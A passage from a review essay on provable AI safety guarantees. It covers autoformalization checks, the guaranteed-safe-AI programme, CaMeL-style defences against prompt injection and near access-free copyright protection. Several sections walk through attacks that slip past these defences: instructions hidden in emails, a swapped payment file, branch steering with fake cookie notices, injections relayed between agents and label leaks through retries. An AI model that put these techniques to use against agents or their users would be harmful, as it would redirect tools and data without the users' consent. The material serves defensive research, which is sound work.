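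The solver's verdict can't be used to detect such an error either. Suppose that a problem requires a number greater than 5, and a language model writes "less than 5". Both conditions have solutions, so the solver reports each as satisfiable. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, a check based only on the verdict must give the same score to two translations with the same verdict. This result is nearly immediate. They also found that 260 of 950 translations by language models produced the expected verdict but were not equivalent to the reference formula.

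Developers can look for other signs of error, but these provide only statistical evidence:

- **Agreement between translations.** With a single translation, Amazon's guardrail approved 27 of the 558 incorrect answers. If three translations had failed independently at that rate, all three would have failed on the same answer less than once in the whole test. The guardrail still approved 10, so the errors probably have common causes, such as wording that misleads every model or a mistake in the rules.
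- **A round trip.** Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a model translate a formula back into English and then into logic again, and use a solver to compare the two formulas. They treat a match as evidence that the translation is faithful. A consistent misreading would survive the round trip. On Singh and colleagues' data, a check of this kind ranked a correct translation above a wrong one only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%.
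- **A trained grader.** Singh and colleagues trained a language model to grade translations, and it ranked the correct one higher 96% of the time.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) try to prove something about the translation itself. Their example is the requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". One model might translate this as requiring any valid credential, and another as requiring both a certificate and a signed token authorising payments. A solver orders such candidate translations from strictest to loosest. A language model then decides, one step at a time, whether the extra cases a looser candidate allows still meet the requirement.

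The researchers prove that if the language model never wrongly accepts a step, the chosen formula is at least as strict as the requirement, even if all the candidates are poor. The method made no unsafe choices in 20 cases that experts judged, while a majority vote among candidates made five. But the researchers confirmed at least three unsafe choices in a further 152 cases, so the theorem's premise is sometimes false. The method still improves the translation, and the theorem only assumes that the model avoids one kind of error in one kind of question.

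Sometimes the document has no single correct translation. Ryanair's policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't specify whether this includes those who travelled anyway. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found in experiments with legal texts that language models often concluded that a statement followed from a contract because they added an unstated assumption, while a solver treated the question as open. Somebody has to decide which assumptions belong in the rules. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, names translation and getting people to agree on rules among the field's biggest challenges.

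### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove much more than that an answer agrees with a handbook. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, with three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For an AI that balances a power grid, it would include how voltages respond to each command.
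- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of a blackout in any year stays below some limit.
- The **verifier** produces a proof or a probability bound that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and failures became rare once engineers understood the theory better.

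The world model must cover every effect relevant to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where possible, it should also include outcomes that may never happen, as a precaution. This makes the guarantee more robust, but if the model allows for too many bad outcomes, there may be nothing useful left to prove.

Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof about what an AI will do to human bodies or societies would rest on a model with large gaps. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that the basic laws governing everyday matter are known, and that engineering disciplines already have precise models for many purposes. He adds that engineers can design new systems to be provably safe, so they do not need to verify arbitrary ones.

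The reply is convincing for some properties of a program's own behaviour. A programmer can structure a program so that a proof rules out certain memory errors, or shows that two motors never run in opposite directions. But proving that a program never damages anything else also requires a description of everything it might affect. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and no design choice in the program supplies a model of that database. For a piece of synthetic DNA, the missing description would be of human biology. Dickson's objection therefore seems right about broad claims that an AI will cause no harm, but weak against claims about bounded components. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists guaranteed safety among its research goals, but states that sound models of physical laws "remain challenging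 to construct".

Specifications have the same translation problem as Amazon's rules, particularly if language models write them. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examined two models on 303 reasoning problems. A language model judging the formal versions caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler changes to the premises. The paper identifies this as a possible gap in guaranteed safe AI.

### The British programme in 2026

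The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since narrowed that aim. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop specialised ones. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for that team into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

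Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, and it is due to end in late 2027. The reasons ARIA gave for the change were the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, so the change does not settle the dispute about world models. It also moves the work towards systems that are easier to specify. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control.

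Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them. For a firewall, people would have to check that its rules allow the right connections. A verified firewall would still pass a harmful command that arrives over a permitted connection.

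## What stays open when an agent is provably protected from injected instructions?

Information-flow control limits what a prompt injection can do, even if the model follows it. In these systems, ordinary software labels each piece of data with its origin, and sometimes with who may see it, then uses the labels to restrict where the data can go. This doesn't require detecting malicious text. The best-known agent system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025.

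### One email request in CaMeL

CaMeL uses two language models. The planner sees the user's request but never reads untrusted text, and the reader processes untrusted text but has no access to tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

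1. The planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, asks the reader for Bob's address and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because anybody could have written it.
3. The reader returns an address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too, because it came from the email.
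4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is one that the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user for approval.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to an outsider. The planner never receives the instruction, so the program has no line that forwards files. The reader receives it and may follow it, but the most it can do is return a different address. The policy in step 4 then catches the substitution, much like the mail assistant's address rule in the first section. Willison's original design had no such policy, so the reminder would have gone to the attacker.

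### The guarantee and its premises

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. An agent has control-flow integrity if the plan it follows depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may branch, and untrusted data may determine which branch the agent takes. An agent is CaMeL-secure under a policy S if it also enforces S on every tool call. If S is empty, being CaMeL-secure is the same as having control-flow integrity, so calling an agent CaMeL-secure means little unless one knows what S contains.

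| The guarantee depends on | What must be true | How the email request could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | It expresses what the user wants | The user pastes in a request that an attacker wrote |
| The policy | It forbids the harmful calls | It trusts every colleague, and an attacker controls a colleague's account |
| The interpreter | It labels every value that depends on untrusted data | The address loses its label before step 4 |
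| The tools | They have correct labels and do only what their descriptions say | The email tool also sends a copy to somebody else |

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) criticises the assumption that the user's request can be trusted, since a phishing message can persuade someone to submit a prompt that an attacker wrote. In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers write that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved" and that users have to specify and maintain policies. People who must approve one action after another may also start approving everything.

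Each policy checks a single tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that such policies cannot naturally express a rule about the whole task, for example that an agent must eventually resolve or escalate every security incident it opens. An agent can therefore comply with every policy and still leave the user's task undone.

### Attacks on the content of a permitted answer

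If a user asks for a summary of an email, the plan is to have the reader write one and then show it to the user. If the sender falsely wrote that a meeting has moved, the summary may repeat the claim. The guarantee still holds, because the agent followed its plan and sent no data to the wrong place, but the user has received false information. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not inspect the final answer, which could also pass on an attacker's instruction to a person who then carries it out. They suggest scanning answers for suspicious text, but that scan would be another classifier that attackers can try to fool.

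Labels cannot solve this because they record where a claim came from, not whether it is true. The user asked for the content of an untrusted email, so the correct and manipulated answers have the same label. A policy could keep all untrusted content out of answers, but then the agent could not summarise emails.

The same problem can cost money. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested their own agent on tasks that include reading a file and making the payment it describes. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs, and in both the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's developers had also seen this kind of attack succeed, and they consider it outside their threat model. Because four independent systems failed in similar ways, Garby and colleagues conclude that information-flow control has reached its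 limit here. This seems right, because the user has told the agent to pay whomever the file names.

### Attacks that choose between permitted actions

An agent that operates a computer through its screen needs a plan with many branches, because the planner cannot know in advance what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents, and the plans contained about 40 branches on average. A typical branch closes a cookie notice if there is one. The paper showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it and visit the attacker's website. This attack, which the paper calls branch steering, doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the plan already included a click on a cookie notice.

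CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A tool that sends email has an obvious effect, but a click at some point on the screen might open a preview or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested their agent without policies. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but some attacks got past both.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested branch steering in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026). The attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 tests (87.8%) against the adapted CaMeL without policies, and in 67 of 74 against an ordinary agent. Fixing the plan in advance therefore gave almost no protection against these attacks.

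Their own system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. The limits specify which websites the agent may contact and, where a description of the site is available, which operations it may perform there and with what values. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, whereas 174 did when the researchers switched off the protection that each attack was meant to test. Several problems remained:

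- The planner has to translate the user's wishes into limits. In 30 cases that the researchers checked by hand, it did so correctly in 28. One of the other two sets of limits was too strict, and the other allowed an operation that the user had not authorised.
- Without a description of a site's operations, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. All 14 attacks that misused another operation on a permitted site then succeeded.
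- In 13 of 1,223 cases from another benchmark, a compromised tool received exactly the call it should have received and did something harmful with it. COBRA cannot detect this, nor can it judge the meaning of free text that the agent is allowed to post.

The protection also makes agents less useful. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 140 of 361 computer tasks, while the same model in an ordinary agent completed 184.

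### LLMbda and noninterference

CaMeL's developers did not prove that their interpreter tracks information correctly. Garby and colleagues first published such a proof in February 2026, for LLMbda, a small programming language they designed. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and every operation passes labels on to its results. Programs can call language models and run code that the models write.

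The proven property is a form of noninterference. For secrecy, noninterference means that if two runs of a program start from inputs that differ only in their secrets, someone who sees only the public results cannot tell the runs apart. For trust, it means that untrusted inputs cannot influence any result that lacks the untrusted label.

The exact statement has to allow for chance, because language models choose their words partly at random, and for runs that never finish, for example because a policy check stops them. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities of the public result x with two different secrets. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(x) for which

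μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, and Σ ω(x) ≤ 1.

The theorem rules out an agent that always answers "yes" with one secret and always "no" with the other, because ω would have to be at least 1 for each answer, for a total of 2. If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be identical. But the theorem permits an agent that always answers "yes" with one secret, and with the other answers "yes" half the time and otherwise stops. Anyone who notices that it stopped knows which secret it had. Most guarantees of this type allow such a leak because a single run reveals so little.

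Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, and it covers every program in the language. They verified the same interpreter that calls the language model, so there is less room for a gap between proof and product like the one in Bluetooth. The guarantee still depends on the developer labeling data sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool. The theory also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, but a real bank's systems are outside it.

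### Leaks in CaMeL's interpreter and retry loop

Garby and colleagues studied CaMeL's code and found several ways for information to lose its label. If a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, the variable's final value can reveal the secret even if it didn't change. CaMeL's interpreter updates the label only when the variable changes, so an unchanged variable that reveals a secret can still be labeled public. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. The interpreter also treats some untrusted values as trusted once the program inserts them into a longer text.

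CaMeL can also leak information outside its interpreter. When a plan fails, CaMeL tries again, using a loop in ordinary Python that does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the leak, but without a formal guarantee.

These are flaws in the software, and Garby and colleagues do not report anyone using them against a real user. An outsider who controls only an email cannot write the plan, so an attack would depend on the planner producing one with a suitable flaw. The danger is greater if the planner is compromised. LLMbda's theorem covers that case too, as long as the plan does not use the override described below.

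### The price of enforcing policies

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. They paired 16 tasks with nine attacks each, ran everything three times, and compared CaMeL with Randori, the agent they built in LLMbda. Some CaMeL runs did not finish, so its totals are lower.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
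|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies (two models) | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies (two models) | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori (three models) | 103 of 144 | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori without overrides (two models) | 56 of 96 | 0 of 864 |

With policies on, CaMeL's completion rate fell from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5, because the policies made many of the tasks impossible. The policies prevented only a few attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That small number probably understates their value, because in 97 of the 144 pairs the attack needs an action that would not normally appear in the plan, so CaMeL can stop it without a policy. The results for an agent without policies are very different in the branch steering tests, where the harmful action is already in the plan.

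Two of the five successful attacks involved a task in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planner wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The plan was fixed in advance, as control-flow integrity requires, but it let whoever controlled the file use any tool the program could call.

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, even though Randori's checks were always on. This was partly due to an override called endorsement, which lets the planner declare in advance that the program may treat a certain untrusted value as trusted. Both successful attacks on Randori depended on an endorsement. A second theorem shows that endorsements cannot expose secrets, but nothing in the theory stops the planner from endorsing too much. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its advantage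 over CaMeL with policies isn't evidence that a proof makes an agent more useful.

### Several agents working together

Many systems now have one agent that delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent fetched the records from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third sent the message. The coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, whose planner treats whatever its caller writes as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached that planner as part of the request, and the third agent also emailed the data to an outsider.

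In any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will provably break control-flow integrity. The proof assumes only that users can ask agents to return results and pass them on.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries labeled data, which the receiving planner cannot read. The first planner's program and the instructions it gives to other agents then depend only on the user's request and other trusted information, and so do the programs those agents' planners write. Repeating this argument down the hierarchy establishes control-flow integrity for the whole system. Because the labels travel with the data, developers can also enforce policies across agents.

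The proof still permits branch steering. If a plan sends one request when a tool returns "yes" and another when it returns "no", an attacker who controls the tool's output can choose between them. The result is weaker than noninterference, under which untrusted data can't change what the system visibly does. The proof also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency on a tool's output. Multi-CaMeL is built on CaMeL's interpreter, which misses some, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their software may therefore not always enforce the rule. Multi-CaMeL does avoid the leak through retries, because it doesn't retry.

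In tests with five models and no policies, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. These tests are weak evidence about the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. On a set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the first drop was 13.4 points and the second was less than one.

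### Contextual Integrity Verification

CaMeL leaves the language models unchanged and controls what happens around them. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposes to enforce trust inside the model. In Contextual Integrity Verification, software gives every token a trust level according to its source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's text, tool outputs, documents and web pages. The software then uses a secret key to compute a tag from the token, its trust level and its position:

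tag = HMAC-SHA-256(key; token, trust level, position).

Nobody without the key can change the token or its level and produce a matching tag. The tag therefore shows that the level has not changed since the software assigned it, but not that the level was right or that the text is harmless. If a user copies an attacker's message into the chat, the message gets a valid tag as user text. The guarantee also requires that the key stay secret and the server remain uncompromised. Gupta acknowledges that the method does not address attacks between texts of the same level.

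A second theorem concerns the model's attention mechanism, through which each position in a text draws on other positions. It states that a low-trust token cannot affect the model's internal state at any position with higher trust. To ensure this, the software would have to stop higher-trust positions from drawing on lower-trust ones. The formula Gupta prints instead stops lower-trust positions from drawing on higher-trust ones, which helps keep high-trust text confidential but leaves it open to influence.

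Reversing the inequality would repair the theorem, but it wouldn't protect the model's answer. Each token the model writes inherits the lowest trust level of anything before it. Once a web page is part of the conversation, the answer has the same trust level as the page, so the theorem allows the page to influence the answer.

Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half without the defence, and describes this as "absolute protection" within the threat model. That is a good test result, but the theorem does not explain it. The prompts also came from collections of known attacks, so the result is only weak evidence of how the defence would perform against prompts designed to defeat it.

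### The case for these designs

The main argument for CaMeL and its successors is that many of their premises concern ordinary software. SmoothLLM's theorem assumes that future attacks will be fragile, and a conformal bound assumes that future prompts will resemble past ones. Developers cannot confirm either assumption by reading code. People can check whether an interpreter passes labels on correctly, which is how Garby and colleagues found CaMeL's leaks. They then proved that their own interpreter has no such leaks, whatever the language model does. People who use an agent on someone else's servers cannot inspect its code there, so they would need other evidence, such as hardware attestation, that the servers run the expected software.

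In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) considers CaMeL an important advance. He quotes a news report that contrasts CaMeL, which treats models as untrusted components, with the failed strategy of having models police themselves. Control-flow integrity prevents an attacker from adding any new action, however the injected instruction is worded. Foerster and colleagues add that an attacker who can only steer between branches has more difficulty when the plan is specific to the task and contains several checks, because he must deceive the model that reads the untrusted content several times in the right order.

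A plan written in advance can also be checked before it runs. CaMeLoT, the system by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, translates the plan into a simple model of its possible steps and automatically searches for a sequence that breaks a rule. It can establish, for example, that an agent never disconnects a computer from the network without approval. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the test shows what checking the whole plan adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails in practice.

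The argument is weaker where security depends partly on a language model's judgement. In COBRA the planner writes the limits, and in Randori it decides what to endorse. Both require judging what the user wants, and inspecting the interpreter cannot show that the judgement is right. Policies that people write for a few well-understood tools don't depend on a model in this way, though they can also be wrong.

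Such policies suit an agent with a narrow job better than a general assistant. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes other researchers' designs, which deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A bank may be happy with an agent that can pay only approved suppliers, but an assistant meant to deal with whatever arrives in the inbox would lose much of its usefulness.

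## How could a proof against copying permit verbatim copying?

An attacker can get what he wants from an agent that keeps control-flow integrity, because the definition of control-flow integrity covers less than the user needs. A definition meant to stop models from copying has the same weakness. Models memorise parts of their training data. For example, Llama-3.1-70B can reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim when given the book's first few words (Vijayavallabh, 2026, *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*). A user who publishes such text may infringe copyright without knowing it.

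### Near access-freeness

In US law, a person who sues for copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access. Let p be the model's probabilities and safe_C those of a model trained without the protected work C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work C,

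p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

Adding this up over all outputs that are substantially similar to C gives

Pr[p copies C] ≤ 2ᵏ · Pr[safe_C copies C].

A model trained without a poem is very unlikely to write it by accident. If that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and k is 10, the real model copies the poem with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰, or about one in 10²⁷. This doesn't hold when a user pastes the poem into the prompt and asks the model to print it, because the safe model would copy it too. Vyas and colleagues accept this, since a word processor would do the same.

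Their main construction turns any training procedure into one that comes with a bound of this kind:

1. Split the training data into two halves so that no protected work appears in both.
2. Train one model on each half. For any protected work, at least one of the two has never seen it and can serve as the safe model.
3. For each possible output, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
4. Divide these numbers by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.

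The combined model's probability for any output is at most 1/Z times that of either model, so k is log₂(1/Z). In this example, adapted from one by Vyas and colleagues, each half contains one poem, and the model trained on it recites that poem half the time:

| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A (first half only) | 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
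| Poem B (second half only) | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Original text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 1 |

Z is about 0.5, so k is about 1. Combining two models that each copy half the time has produced one that practically never copies. In an experiment with a related method, Vyas and colleagues trained an image model on data containing many copies of two pictures, and found neither picture among 2,000 images generated by the protected version.

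The result depends on the first step putting poem A in only one half of the data. If other pages in the second half quote the poem, both models may memorise it, and the combined model will then keep it. Vyas and colleagues discuss this problem and write that their work "does not (and cannot) guarantee" the absence of infringement in all settings.

### A prompt that contains only ideas

Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas, but not the ideas themselves. Anyone may write a rhyming book of advice about fear and loneliness. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model built by the method above can respond to a bare description of this kind with the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

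Cohen chooses a training procedure that builds a lookup table alongside an ordinary model. The table lists each training work under its ideas. If a prompt matches an entry, the model returns the work, and otherwise the ordinary model answers. Suppose the book is in the first half of the data and no other work has the same ideas:

| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
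|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |

The book is the only output that both models can produce, so dividing by Z raises its probability from negligible to 100%. The theorem still holds, but k is 1,000 here, so its bound on the probability of copying is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 100%.

In this construction, k varies by prompt. Vyas and colleagues measured an average of 0.228 bits per token for the larger of their language models, but a few prompts could still have a very large k.

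Nobody would deliberately build such a lookup table into a product, but ordinary memorisation can have a milder version of the same effect. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, give an example with two models and ten possible next tokens. One model has memorised a text and gives its next token a probability of 91% and each of the other nine tokens 1%. The second model gives every token 10%. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.10 for the memorised token and 0.01 for each of the others. These add up to 0.19, so the combined model picks the memorised token with probability 0.10 / 0.19, or 53%. In tests, Segal and colleagues found that earlier methods based on near access-freeness could be highly vulnerable to attacks that extract training data.

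Cohen also discusses Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's experiment on image models. When prompted with a picture's original caption, a protected model copied the picture in 0.40% of attempts, and repeated attempts raised the chance of at least one copy to 13.64%. The captions were a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects. The experimenters had changed the method in a way the original theorem does not cover, so the result is evidence against the general approach but does not directly test the theorem.

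### Many prompts used together

Cohen shows that requiring a small k on every prompt does not prevent verbatim copying either. Suppose the safe model ignores its prompt and answers 0 or 1 at random, while the real model answers the prompt "7" with the seventh bit of its training data, and likewise for every other number. The real model is twice as likely as the safe model to give the correct bit, so k is 1 on every prompt. A user who asks for each bit in turn obtains all the training data.

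A smaller k only slows this down. If k is 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who asked for each bit 5,400 times and took the majority answer would recover a page of 1,250 characters with more than 99% probability.

The definition limits each answer separately, so the allowances add up over a conversation even though no single answer in this example copies anything. With k at 10, a conversation of 100 prompts has a total allowance of 1,000 bits, which is enough to cancel the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in the book example. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, found a related problem in a definition of when a model must credit its sources. A model can satisfy that definition perfectly for each token and still violate it for the whole text.

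Allowances can add up within a single answer too. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that draws on a capable model but keeps its output close to that of a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text, with an allowance for each token. Vijayavallabh calculates that, at the developers' own setting, a 200-token answer has a total allowance of 600 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The safe model would produce a typical protected passage of 50 tokens with probability e⁻¹⁶⁰, so an allowance of 160 nats is enough to raise the bound on the probability of copying it to 100%. The bound was 100% for all 758 protected passages in the test, although the method kept within its allowance in more than 100,000 outputs.

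Vijayavallabh proposes instead drawing n complete answers from the safe model and picking one. This can multiply the probability of any text by at most n, however long the text is. With 64 answers, the probability of producing the typical passage is at most about 10⁻⁶⁸. But the chosen answer can be no better than the best of the 64, and the largest safe model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks is far less capable than leading models.

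Cohen concludes that near access-freeness is an inadequate definition, much like cryptographic definitions that left out a real attacker's goal, but that it may still be useful in many ordinary settings. Some lawyers also object to its legal basis. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a person who copied a work cannot defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

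### Clean-room copyright protection

Cohen's replacement is modelled on an engineering practice. A company that wants to make a product compatible with a competitor's gives its engineers a description of what the competitor's product does, but no access to the product itself. If their product turns out similar to the competitor's, the engineers must have arrived at the similarity independently.

The definition compares the same user in two situations. In the clean room, the user works with a model whose training data excluded a protected work and everything derived from it. In the real world, the training data included them.

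- A user is **β-blameless** if, whichever protected work is left out, the probability of copying it or any work absent from the training data is at most β in the clean room.
- A training procedure is **(κ, β)-clean** if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ in the real world.

Both probabilities concern the work the user finally produces, after any number of prompts and with whatever the user already knew. The definition therefore covers the two cases near access-freeness missed.

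Cohen proves that a developer can meet it with differential privacy, a property of training procedures. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ.

The same inequality holds for anything people later do with the model, including asking it thousands of questions. Near access-freeness restricts only the model's outputs, so even a model that stores its whole training set can satisfy it.

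The proof also requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any protected work. It could include one parody of the *Abbey Road* album cover, but not two. Removing everything derived from a work then changes at most one item, so a blameless user copies that work with probability at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works from which the training data derive, and allowing β for works outside the data, gives

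κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

Cohen takes ε = 5 and N = 200,000, which makes e^ε · N about 30 million. If δ is negligible, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A best-selling novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵ for these cases, which are larger than the formula allows. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee might just cover the toast but would not cover the novel. The bound is probably pessimistic, since most of the 200,000 works will be unrelated to what the user is writing.

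### Which premises could a developer check?

| Premise | Can the developer check it? |
|---|---|
| The training procedure is differentially private | Yes, from its code and settings |
| At most one training item derives from each protected work | Perhaps for tens of thousands of items, at considerable expense |
| The user is β-blameless | No, and neither can the user |

Checking the dataset requires legal judgement and knowledge of works outside it, because two items may both derive from a third work that the developer never collected. Cohen considers such checking hopeless for the data used to train a large model from scratch, but plausible for the smaller datasets used to adapt one. A developer could also commission new works, or buy data from a supplier who accepts liability for mistakes.

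Cohen admits to having no good argument that users can be blameless enough, except that people are constantly exposed to protected works and still manage not to copy them. That is a reasonable basis for believing β is small, but not for assigning it a value. To confirm a β of one in a billion by testing, a user would need about three billion attempts without a single copy.

Cohen therefore proposes a rule for compensation that doesn't depend on blamelessness. The developer would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could establish by examining the data.

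Near access-freeness assumes that the safe model does not copy. This premise is easier to test, but the result depends on how the developer tests it. Vijayavallabh found that Llama-3.1-70B reproduced none of the protected passages when given their first 14 tokens, but leaked text from 31 of 50 when given 150 tokens.

Saha, Huang and colleagues object in *The Access–Similarity Lens* that outsiders cannot audit either definition. They propose limiting how reliably anyone can tell from a model whether its training data included a work, and how often anyone can reconstruct the work. A copyright holder who does better than the stated limit has refuted the guarantee, but as with red-teaming, failed attempts cannot confirm it.

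### The unit of protection in differential privacy

Cohen needs a golden dataset because differential privacy protects one unit of data at a time, which causes the same difficulty in protecting personal information. Google's report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model trained from scratch with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Apart from δ, adding or removing one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. But Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. For seven copies of a sequence, the general formula allows a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and an address that appears on hundreds of web pages has even weaker protection. Google detected no memorisation in a test on about a million training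 samples, whereas all the earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised some text. VaultGemma still learned facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), it averaged 39.5% for factual accuracy on science topics, compared with 50.4% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size without such a guarantee. A model has to learn widely repeated facts to be useful, and the guarantee does not distinguish them from widely repeated secrets.

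## What do proofs that no guardrail can be perfect show?

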